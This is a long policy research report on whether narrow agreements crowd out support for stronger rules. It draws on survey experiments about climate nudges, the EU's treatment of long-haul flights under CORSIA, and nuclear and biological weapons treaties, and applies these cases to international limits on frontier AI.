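After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the government and grassroots groups in Japan urged people to use less electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The others either read about it without a checklist or read nothing. People who completed the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

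Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reported that those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. This suggests that the more people feel they have achieved, the more their support falls. The evidence is weaker than the main result because Werfel could randomize who got the checklist but not how much electricity people had saved, and heavy savers may differ in other ways.

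A New Zealand experiment with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks (small rural properties) produced a similar result. Some owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this reduced their support for climate policy in farming, and that it was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policy. As with the retirement nudge, the effect was weaker when the small step and the larger policy addressed different problems.

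### Evidence against a general effect

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies of what happens after people take up one environmentally friendly habit. On average, their support for environmental policy barely changed (−0.01 standard deviations), and they became slightly more likely to say they would take up another such habit (0.17 standard deviations). This is evidence against the idea that people generally treat one good deed as an excuse to skip the next.

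Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated the analysis with 38 studies and more than 26,000 people. They found strong evidence that one environmental act has no effect on other behavior, but they did not examine policy support. Crowding out is often explained by moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. They noted that several studies had cast doubt on whether moral licensing can be replicated. Werfel's test of whether feeling virtuous made people oppose government action was inconclusive.

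An average effect near zero can hide effects in both directions. After saving energy, some people may come to see themselves as environmentalists and want stricter policy, while others may decide they have done their share. *Moderating spillover* examined when each happens and found that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. One condition for reduced support was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry.

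The two reviews pooled studies of personal habits, so they count more heavily against Werfel's result than against the carbon tax experiments, which compared one government policy with another. A narrow AI agreement is also a government policy, and few citizens would feel that they had personally contributed to it. Their support for stronger rules would therefore depend more on what they believe about the agreement's effects than on a sense of having done their part.

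### When people think the problem is being solved

Werfel's 2017 paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, attributes the loss of support to people's belief that enough progress has been made. This would explain why the remedy in the carbon tax experiment seemed to work, and why a checklist with a single easy action made no significant difference in Japan. It may also explain why results vary so much between studies, since a reminder to recycle may convince one group that the problem is under control and make another think about how much is left to do.

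But perceived progress can't be the whole explanation. In one of Werfel's follow-up surveys, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, even though stating that opinion made no progress on the problem. In the carbon tax experiments, even people who knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available. They may have welcomed a respectable way to avoid an unpleasant cost. Susan Clayton, a psychologist not involved in Werfel's research, offered Scientific American a third explanation, that people want to do their fair share but no more.

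These explanations suggest different remedies. If people overrate the small step, accurate information should help. If they mainly want to avoid the cost, making the stronger measure cheaper would be more useful. In the last carbon tax experiment, support was 73 percent among people told that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. That could help with either problem because it presents the small action as incomplete.

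Whether a nuclear launch pledge reduces support for frontier limits may depend on how people classify it. People who think of the pledge as nuclear policy would have no more reason to drop frontier limits than the participants who saw the retirement nudge had to drop the carbon tax. But if they think of both measures as "controlling AI", they might conclude that governments are already dealing with the problem, and headlines tend to encourage this view. Frontier limits would at first seem to burden only a few large companies, which should make a loss of support less likely, but opponents would presumably stress that the public would have to wait for medical treatments and cheap services.

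### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether company commitments, government AI safety institutes or summit declarations change support for binding AI rules. Several studies have tested closely related questions.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a survey experiment on safeguards. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined that they worked for a technology company and had come to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some learned that the company had safeguards to reduce the chance that the model would suffer, some learned that it had none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. Participants then said whether they supported the company's project. The experiment did not measure support for a law, so it did not test whether safeguards crowd out support for stronger rules.

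*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust in AI companies and perceptions of risk predict support for slowing AI development. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether a new pledge would change trust or support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven countries and finds that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, but finds no significant link between support and trust in technology companies. If these findings reflect cause and effect, a narrow agreement that made AI seem less dangerous would reduce support for regulation, while one that only improved the companies' reputation would have little effect.

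An experiment to settle the question could randomly assign people to read one of five texts:

1. A text that mentions no agreement.
2. An accurate description of the pledge by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.
3. The same description, plus a sentence explaining that the pledge does not limit how capable AI systems may become.
4. The same description, plus a sentence presenting the pledge as the first step toward broader limits.
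5. A description of an agreement between the two countries on something unrelated, such as fishing.

Everyone would then say whether they supported a treaty that capped the computation used to train AI models. The fifth group is needed because news of any agreement between two rivals could increase support for a larger treaty by making it seem more achievable. Comparing the second group with the fifth would separate that effect from crowding out. The experimenters should also ask how much progress people think governments have made, but only after the treaty question, to avoid influencing answers to it. They should repeat the treaty question a month later, because an effect that disappears within weeks would matter little.

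The groups would have to be much larger than those in the carbon tax experiments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 people

or about 7,650 in all. A second version could replace the nuclear pledge with the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. For the text on its limits, the experimenters could use real figures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how fully the companies had carried out their commitments and found a range from 13 to 83 percent.

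### How much public opinion matters for treaties

Even a clear result would show only what people say in surveys. Respondents to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Governments have not turned those preferences into limits on frontier AI, so a lack of public support is probably not the main obstacle, and a drop of a few points would change little for now.

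Public opinion also has few formal ways to affect a treaty. Two presidents can make a pledge without asking a legislature. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a formal treaty, so 34 senators can block it regardless of national opinion, and they may care more about their party and their own states. In China, where national leaders do not face competitive elections, a change in public opinion would have even less direct influence on negotiations.

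Public opinion could matter much more after a serious accident, when many people demand action at once. A narrow agreement might then serve as an excuse for not doing more, or it might already have reduced public attention, as concern about nuclear testing fell after the 1963 test ban. Surveys taken in calm conditions are a poor guide to either possibility.

Between such moments, a proposal survives mainly because a few campaigners, legislative staff and officials keep working on it. They would be harder to recruit for an experiment on AI than ordinary respondents, and some would guess its purpose, but testing several hundred of them would be more informative than testing thousands of ordinary respondents.

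## Did the aviation scheme CORSIA displace stronger regulation?

Environmental campaigners think CORSIA prevents stronger regulation. SASHA Coalition's *How is CORSIA delaying aviation decarbonisation?* (2026) argues that the scheme is used to justify leaving long-haul flights out of the EU's carbon market. CORSIA has probably helped to keep this exemption in place, but it can't have been the original cause, because the EU suspended its charges on those flights four years before the scheme existed.

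### How long-haul flights left the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has made power stations and factories pay for their carbon dioxide since 2005. In 2008 the EU decided to include airlines from 2012. The law applied to all international flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. An American airline flying from New York to Paris would have paid for the carbon dioxide from the whole flight, including the part over the Atlantic.

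Other governments objected that the EU had no right to charge for emissions outside its own airspace. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, "stopped the clock" by pausing the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Business Travel News reported that the Commission said it was optimistic that ICAO would establish a global framework. Flights within Europe stayed in the carbon market.

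The Commission then proposed charging for the part of each flight in European airspace. Political leaders in Britain, France and Germany wanted to charge only for flights between European airports. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, this would have covered a quarter of the emissions that the original law did. The European Parliament's environment committee voted against the narrower scope, but in 2014 the full Parliament approved it until 2017. Nichols reported in *EU accused of "compromise too far" as it ditches aviation emissions rules* that green campaigners called the vote a capitulation to threats from China, the United States and others.

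ICAO's member states adopted CORSIA in 2016. In 2019 their assembly passed a resolution containing the exclusivity clause, which calls CORSIA the only global market-based measure for carbon dioxide from international flights. A market-based measure makes companies pay for emissions, for example by buying permits or credits, and lets them decide how to cut emissions. Calling CORSIA the only global measure rules out very little by itself, because the EU's scheme is regional. The clause is useful against the EU because the resolution also gives a purpose, which is to avoid a patchwork of overlapping national and regional measures.

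An assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, so the clause works mainly as an argument. ICAO has used it well beyond carbon markets. In its *CORSIA Newsletter May 2026* (2026), ICAO objected to proposals for aviation taxes and levies, including ones meant to fund climate and development aid, arguing that they don't fit the assembly's decisions.

The EU renewed its exemption several times. The most serious challenge came in June 2022, when the Parliament voted 479 to 130 to charge for all flights leaving the European Economic Area, according to the European Parliament's *Urgent action needed to reduce emissions in the aviation sector*. Environmental groups and the large European low-cost airlines supported the change. The trade publication GreenAir News reported that the Council, which represents the member governments, blocked it. Under the compromise, the carbon market covered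 flights within Europe and departures to Britain and Switzerland, while CORSIA covered flights to and from other participating countries. The exemption would end on December 31, 2026, and the Commission had to assess CORSIA before then.

### What an airline pays under each scheme

The EU caps total emissions, lowers the cap every year, and issues a matching number of allowances, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. An airline must hand over an allowance for every tonne it emits on the flights covered. Airlines used to receive some allowances free, but the EU ended that in 2026, according to the German research institute SWP (2026).

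CORSIA has no cap. The sector may emit as much as it likes, but airlines must buy credits to offset emissions above a baseline of 85 percent of the 2019 level. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else avoided or removed, for example by protecting a forest. The share of its emissions that an airline must offset is

(sector emissions − baseline) / sector emissions

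If 2019 emissions are set at 100, the baseline is 85. In a year when the sector emits 105, it must offset 20, so the share is

20 / 105 ≈ 19 percent

Each airline then offsets 19 percent of its own emissions on the routes covered. The share would be 29 percent if the sector emitted 120, and 50 percent if it emitted 170. CORSIA therefore becomes more demanding as aviation grows, without any new decision by governments.

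The cost also depends on the prices of credits and allowances, which change with the market. The table uses invented prices of $20 per credit and $80 per allowance for a flight that emits 100 tonnes.

| | CORSIA | EU carbon market |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes the airline pays for | 19 | 100 |
| Price per tonne | $20 | $80 |
| Cost of the flight's emissions | About $380 | $8,000 |
| Saving if the airline emits one tonne less | About $4 | $80 |

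At these prices the EU charge is 21 times as high. Most of that gap would remain even if a credit cost $80, the same as an allowance, because the airline would still pay for only 19 tonnes under CORSIA, or about $1,520.

The last row matters most for emissions. An airline deciding whether to buy a more efficient aircraft compares the aircraft's price with the money it would save. CORSIA adds very little to that saving, while the EU scheme adds the full price of an allowance for each tonne of CO2 the airline avoids emitting.

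Doubtful credits would weaken CORSIA further. Transport & Environment says the overwhelming majority of the credits now available come from artificial adjustments, which a UN review team found did not reflect real reductions. The group campaigns against CORSIA, so its account may be one-sided. But if only half of the credits were genuine, the 19 percent in the example would effectively be less than 10 percent.

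### The 2026 review

The EU law set conditions for continuing to rely on CORSIA. The scheme's environmental integrity and ambition had to be in line with the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and participating countries had to account for more than 70 percent of international aviation emissions. According to GreenAir News, the Commission concluded in July 2026 that CORSIA had not met these conditions and that ICAO had not strengthened it.

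The scheme came close on participation. ALS's *What new EU rules mean for the aviation industry* (2026), a reposted news article, puts its coverage at about 70 percent and mentions "shortcomings" in the methods behind the credits. That figure may also overstate what governments enforce. A group of companies and campaigners pointed out in *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026) that the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia had not put CORSIA into national law.

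The negative finding required the Commission to propose extending the carbon market "as appropriate" to flights leaving Europe. It proposed covering only flights to airports within 5,000 kilometers of Frankfurt, starting in 2029. Airlines would pay for emissions on a flight from Paris to Dubai but not on one from Paris to New York. Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* estimates that the carbon market would then cover about 59 percent of emissions from flights leaving Europe, up from 44 percent. The group's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* puts the revenue lost by leaving out longer flights at about €4.2 billion.

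The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme was working well by then, the EU would return to charging mainly for flights within Europe. If not, the Commission might propose charging for every departure. In return, the proposal also offered airlines €15 billion in support for cleaner fuels and technology for 2029–2040, compared with €1.5 billion over eight years under the current rules.

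ICAO tried to prevent the extension before the Commission had published its assessment. It wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on May 15 (Lecca, 2026, *UN aviation agency urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights*). After the proposal came out, ICAO (2026) warned that airlines might pay twice for the same emissions. It also noted that the EU and its members had been instrumental in building the consensus for CORSIA.

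The warning about double charging is weak because airlines could deduct their CORSIA costs. In the example above, an airline flying to Dubai would buy $380 of credits and subtract that from its $8,000 EU bill, paying $8,000 in total. The complaint about consensus is harder to answer, because governments that accepted CORSIA partly to escape the EU's charges could reasonably feel cheated if the EU imposed them anyway. They might then be less willing to make a similar bargain.

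Opposition to the EU's emissions plan continued at an ICAO meeting in Montreal in November. Saudi Arabia wanted CORSIA to be the only emissions plan for international aviation, Lampert (2026) reported for Reuters in *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*. Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt supported its call for a global approach. Qatar also asked ICAO to study how the EU's plan would affect CORSIA. Several European countries disagreed with Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

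All four of these governments have airports inside the 5,000-kilometer zone, so they had reasons to object even without the 2019 resolution. But the Saudi demand shows how a government can try to broaden an exclusivity clause. The resolution called CORSIA the only *global* measure, and Saudi Arabia wanted it to be the only measure of any kind.

### The latest position in Parliament and Council

Both the Parliament and the member governments must approve the proposal. Peter Liese, the German member leading the Parliament's work on it, previously opposed extending the carbon market to all departing flights. The wider reform survived a key vote in early December, but Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) described continuing disputes over how fast industries must pay and whether foreign carbon credits should count.

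Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of 2026, hoped governments would agree by December so that talks with the Parliament could start early in 2027, according to Argus' *Irish EU council presidency eyes ETS deal by end-2026* (2026). On December 8, the Albanian news site 24 Orë reported that Ireland's compromise draft removes the aviation extension (*Presidenca irlandeze e BE-së propozon heqjen e zgjerimit të tregut të karbonit*, 2026). The same day, the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg reported that Ireland had proposed easing the rules for flights to countries outside the EU (*Ирландия предлага облекчаване на въглеродните разпоредби за авиокомпаниите*, 2026).

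No major news organization appears to have confirmed that the rule would be removed rather than just eased. Even if the report is right, the draft is a starting point for negotiation among governments, and the Parliament would still have to accept the result.

The exemption covers emissions only up to December 31, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, and the EU is unlikely to pass a replacement by then. By law, the wider scope returns in January 2027 unless lawmakers extend the exemption. That may be why an industry body warned in December of higher costs for holidaymakers "next year", as reported in The Irish Times' *EU carbon plan will hike Irish air fares* (2026), even though the Commission's extension would not start until 2029. Lawmakers could still agree on an exemption before airlines have to hand over allowances for 2027.

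### Would long-haul flights have paid without CORSIA?

The EU has had three main chances to charge for long-haul flights, and CORSIA's role was different each time.

CORSIA did not yet exist in 2012–2014, when the EU suspended its charges in response to threats from large trading partners. The hope of a global agreement may still have made a difference, because it let the Commission present the suspension as support for diplomacy. Without that hope, the Commission would have had to give in openly or risk a trade dispute, and it might well have given in.

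The evidence that CORSIA displaced tougher regulation is stronger for 2022. A large majority in the European Parliament supported charging all departing flights for their emissions, so a detailed alternative was available. The governments that blocked it could point to a working global scheme. Without CORSIA, they would have had to defend leaving long-haul flights with no carbon charge while the EU was making other industries pay more. That would have been harder, though they had successfully defended this in 2014 with only the promise of a global scheme.

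France, Czechia, Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Poland made the same argument in a joint note in June 2026, before the Commission's assessment came out (Council of the EU, *Publication of the ETS Aviation Commission's evaluation report*, 2026). In the note, they defended the existing division, with the carbon market inside Europe and CORSIA outside it, as a "carefully calibrated balance", and wanted the Commission to do no more than evaluate the rules. The six countries have about 29 percent of the EU's population. States with more than 35 percent can block a law of this kind, so the six would need another large country, such as Spain or Italy, to stop the extension.

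Yet the 2026 proposal suggests that fear of retaliation still matters more than CORSIA. Brazil, India and China had not joined the scheme's voluntary phase, so if the Commission had wanted to charge for flights that CORSIA failed to cover, it would have started with flights to those countries. It left them out, along with flights to the United States, and included flights to Turkey and the Gulf states. The director of the campaign group Opportunity Green told GreenAir News that the boundary was about power, not climate. Transport & Environment, another campaign group, accepts the proposal as a first step and says that avoiding American and Chinese airports reduces the risk of retaliation.

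The Commission describes the area as the EU's immediate neighborhood, so distance is a more innocent explanation for the limit, but it doesn't fully explain why a European climate law should exempt the longest and most polluting flights. Although the limited proposal would not charge flights to the United States, a US Department of Transportation spokesperson said that the department was "deeply concerned" and would take steps as needed to protect American consumers and businesses.

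Cost has also weakened support for the stronger measure. EasyJet and Ryanair once favored extending the carbon market, but SWP reports that both have changed their minds. Their reversal doesn't show whether CORSIA was the reason, even though their earlier support for the stronger rule makes it look convincing on the citation test. Airlines now complain mainly about the cost of European rules and about passengers changing planes in London or Istanbul to avoid them. Ryanair even wants flights within Europe removed from the carbon market. It may want this to cut its costs or because it prefers CORSIA, which ICAO designed for all international flights between participating countries, including those between European countries.

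Governments have become more cautious about carbon prices in general. The same 2026 reform would slow the yearly reduction in the EU's emissions cap from 4.4 percent to 3.7 percent in 2031–2035 and 1.7 percent after that. High energy prices and foreign competition were among the reasons. If Ireland's draft drops the aviation extension, it will be hard to tell how much of the decision was due to CORSIA and how much to this wider caution.

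CORSIA has meanwhile given companies that run offset projects an interest in limiting the EU scheme. They can sell credits to airlines only if governments keep CORSIA in place and recognize those credits. After the July proposal, a commercial director at the project developer Burn told Argus that leaving longer flights under CORSIA until at least 2032 had removed the biggest barrier between supply and demand for credits. Such companies would probably lobby for a stronger CORSIA, with more countries and higher demand for credits, but they have much less reason to support a European rule that might replace it.

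The record suggests that retaliation threats created the exemption and that CORSIA made it easier to renew, though how much easier is uncertain. I think CORSIA mattered in 2022, but the Council might have refused even without it.

AI regulation faces a similar risk if one country suspends a strict law on frontier systems to help international talks. The talks might produce only a testing scheme or a reporting duty. Restoring the law would then look like an attack on international cooperation, even though the law came first.

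### The case for giving CORSIA more time

ICAO and the airlines argue that the EU is judging a global scheme before it has had time to work. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, wants governments to apply CORSIA fully on all international routes and stresses that it came from negotiation and consensus. Their case is partly persuasive, because the scheme's mandatory phase begins only in 2027 and airlines' first deadline for handing over credits is in 2028. The Commission therefore reached its verdict before anyone could observe how airlines respond to that deadline.

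A global scheme can also cover flights that a charge on European departures cannot, such as those between Singapore and Sydney. CORSIA covers such routes when both countries take part, so it might reduce emissions more worldwide than a strict European rule, even if each airline pays far less per tonne. A common scheme also avoids much of the problem of passengers switching to airports outside Europe. The Association of Asia Pacific Airlines worries that if Europe charges for foreign flights, other regions may introduce their own conflicting measures.

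But time will help with only some of CORSIA's faults. Participation should improve when the mandatory phase begins. The scheme will still offset only emissions growth, instead of setting a cap, unless ICAO's members change it. They could have done so in their 2025 review, but the European Commission found afterwards that they had not strengthened the scheme enough. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites an ICAO paper from that review, which acknowledged that international aviation emissions would keep growing above the baseline because participation was only partial.

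CORSIA is due to end in 2035, which also limits how long anyone can reasonably ask for patience. By the Commission's proposed review in 2032, the mandatory phase will have run for five years and have three left. If ICAO's members have not made the scheme stricter by then, it will be hard to argue that they just needed more time.

The EU could give CORSIA time to develop without exempting the flights CORSIA covers. Airlines could pay the EU carbon price minus the cost of their CORSIA credits. Their real objection is to the higher total cost and the risk of losing passengers to foreign competitors. Those concerns are serious, but they would apply to any strict European rule and have little to do with how new CORSIA is.

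### What happened in shipping

The EU faced a similar choice in shipping and chose to charge for emissions on voyages to and from other countries. Since 2024 its carbon market has covered large ships, which pay for all their emissions on voyages between EU ports and for half of those on voyages between the EU and other countries. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had no global carbon price in force when this coverage began.

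The IMO's members were working on a global measure for shipping emissions, but in October 2025 they postponed the vote for a year, after the United States had threatened countries that supported it. If the EU had exempted international voyages until the IMO was ready, as it did with flights and ICAO, ships on those voyages would have paid nothing for their emissions in the meantime. Instead, in July 2026, the Commission proposed to widen the EU scheme further by including some smaller ships from 2031, while still describing the IMO measure as under development.

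This is consistent with the idea that a weak global agreement makes stronger regional rules harder to adopt, but the two industries differ in other ways. The shipping charge came more than a decade after the aviation dispute, and it covered only half of the emissions from international voyages, whereas the 2008 aviation law covered entire flights. Foreign governments also directed much of their pressure at the IMO's plan. The EU's milder demand, or its experience with airlines, might therefore explain the contrast better than the absence of a shipping version of CORSIA.

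A better test will come if the IMO adopts its measure. The Commission has promised to review the EU scheme in that case, to prevent ships from paying twice while keeping an incentive to cut emissions at European ports. If the global price were much lower than the European one, shipping companies would have the same reason as airlines to ask for the global measure alone.

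## What followed other narrow treaties on weapons and pollution?

The Montreal Protocol and CORSIA concern pollution, and neither required governments to give up something they wanted for their own defense. Weapons treaties resemble limits on frontier AI more closely in that respect, and their results vary widely. A full ban on landmines followed a weak agreement within 16 months. A full ban on nuclear tests was agreed 33 years after a partial one and is still not in force.

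### Nuclear tests go underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, but the talks had stalled over inspections. A small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Tests in the open air were much easier to detect from abroad, and their radioactive fallout had caused protests.

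The table's test counts cover all countries and come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997). The three powers paused testing from November 1958 to September 1961.

| Year | Atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
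| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1965 | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| 1966 | 9 | 67 | 76 |

The three signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere, as the treaty required, although France and China, which had not signed, did so another 69 times. But the total number of tests did not fall. It averaged 60 a year over the eight years before 1963, including a pause by both superpowers, and 65 a year over the eight years after. There were fewer tests than in 1962, but that comparison is misleading because both superpowers were testing very rapidly that year after their pause. The Soviet Union, which had tested underground only twice before the treaty, did so 494 times afterward.

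Some of this was a condition of the treaty's approval. The US Senate had to consent, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, were uneasy. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* supported the treaty provided that the government adopted four safeguards. The first was "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs". The others were well-funded weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better detection of foreign tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the safeguards as key to winning the Senate's approval.

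The officers worried most about "euphoria in the West", meaning that people would feel safer and stop paying for defense. They feared that the treaty would crowd out military effort, just as campaigners fear that a narrow treaty will crowd out further arms control, and they guarded against this in advance. Supporters of the treaty won over skeptics by promising more of the activities it still allowed. The laboratories then had staff and budgets that a full ban would threaten. A president seeking votes for a narrow AI treaty could make a similar bargain, for instance by promising public money for larger training runs.

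The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a significant success for public health but also judges that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine.

It is harder to tell whether the partial ban delayed a full one. Governments set aside a stronger proposal when they signed it, which suggests that it did. However, five years of talks on the stronger proposal had already failed, so the alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty at all. The partial ban more plausibly hurt the chances of a full ban afterwards, by reducing public support for one. Most people had objected to tests because of fallout, and the treaty removed nearly all of it.

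The arguments against a full nuclear test ban in the 1990s give little support to the view that narrow agreements block broader ones. When the Senate considered the ban, Republican opponents argued that it would hamper the modernization of US weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They could have made the same objections if the partial test ban of 1963 had never been signed.

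### From the partial ban to a full one

The next major nuclear treaty was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars all but five countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. There is some evidence linking it to the 1963 test ban treaty. Its preamble recalls the earlier treaty's promise to seek an end to all tests, and the Joint Chiefs had hoped that a widely signed test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb whether or not they had restricted their own tests, so the two treaties may mostly share a cause. The 1968 treaty also placed its main burden on countries without nuclear weapons, so it is a doubtful example of a limit tightening on those who accepted it first.

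The link from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the full test ban is clearer. In 1995 the treaty's members had to decide whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons could withhold their support for an extension, and they used that as leverage. The members made the treaty permanent and, as part of the same package, agreed to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996.

Most of the decline in nuclear testing came before the treaty banning all tests. The number of tests fell from 57 in 1984 to 8 in 1992, as the Cold War ended. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, dates the last Soviet test to October 1990 and the last American one to September 1992. Negotiations on the full ban began only in 1994, so for those two countries the treaty mostly confirmed a halt already in place. It may have mattered more for France and China, which each finished a final series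 of tests in 1996, months before they signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty nearly failed in August 1996, when negotiations at the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus, ended without unanimity. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on September 10 (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026)). But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

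In practice the ban has largely held. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, and the treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty has not entered into force. This restraint could break down. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief warned of reciprocal tests and an arms race. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered tests to begin, but eleven months later the United States had carried out none.

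The test ban does not yet legally cover underground tests, but in practice countries have almost stopped conducting them.

### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments could still make and store them, and several reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Later talks on banning the weapons themselves covered both kinds together and were inconclusive for years. In 1968, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Delegates then argued directly about whether a narrow agreement would lead to a broader one or block it, which is also the question for AI.

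In August 1970, the American delegate James Leonard argued for dealing with biological and chemical weapons separately (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting*, 1970). Biological weapons take time to act, so they are of little use for retaliation, and a country could safely give them up. Armies had used chemical weapons in battle, and some kept them to deter others from doing so. No government would destroy such a stockpile without good evidence that its rivals had done the same, and that evidence was hard to get. Ordinary industry used chlorine and phosgene, which had both served as war gases, and photographs of a factory could not show how much of a weapon it had made. More than sixty countries also kept tear gas for their police. Leonard concluded that an agreement on biological weapons, a fairly simple problem, should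 not have to wait for one on chemical weapons, which was very complex.

Six days later, according to the record of the 493rd meeting, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, replied that the American position was an attempt to create "the appearance of progress". He quoted the Egyptian delegate as saying that a chemical ban would become harder every day that countries kept developing and producing the weapons. Roshchin added that banning only one type would strengthen people who favored using the other. He also said it was odd to present the biological treaty as a step toward a chemical ban when Leonard had admitted not knowing whether one would ever be possible. Twelve non-aligned states had signed a joint memorandum insisting that the chemical and biological bans stay together.

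Leonard had already answered part of this. He argued that the two kinds of weapon did different jobs, so no army would build more chemical weapons to replace its germ weapons. He was probably right about that. The Egyptian objection, that stockpiles would grow and gain defenders over time, was stronger because it did not depend on armies replacing one weapon with the other.

The objectors wanted a broad treaty and refused to accept only the popular half of it. They could block a narrower treaty only while they stayed united. On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies changed their position and proposed a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Once the two superpowers agreed, the remaining objectors had little bargaining power.

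The final text of the Biological Weapons Convention made a stronger promise on chemical weapons than the joint US-Soviet draft of August 5, 1971. The draft, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, would have obliged members only to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. Article IX of the final text also commits them to "the recognized objective of effective prohibition" and to seeking "early agreement". A new line in the preamble calls the treaty a first possible step toward a chemical ban. Article XII, already in the draft, provides for a conference after five years to review, among other things, progress in the chemical weapons talks.

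The General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it feared the treaty might weaken the existing ban on using chemical weapons. China called the treaty a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

The biological treaty called for "early agreement" on chemical weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature nearly 21 years after the biological treaty did. According to the body that carries out the convention, a working group was set up in 1980, and negotiators updated a draft every year from 1984 and finished the text in 1992 (OPCW, 2020). In January 1993, 130 countries signed the convention in three days. During those 21 years, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own civilians, and in 1987 the United States started making them again.

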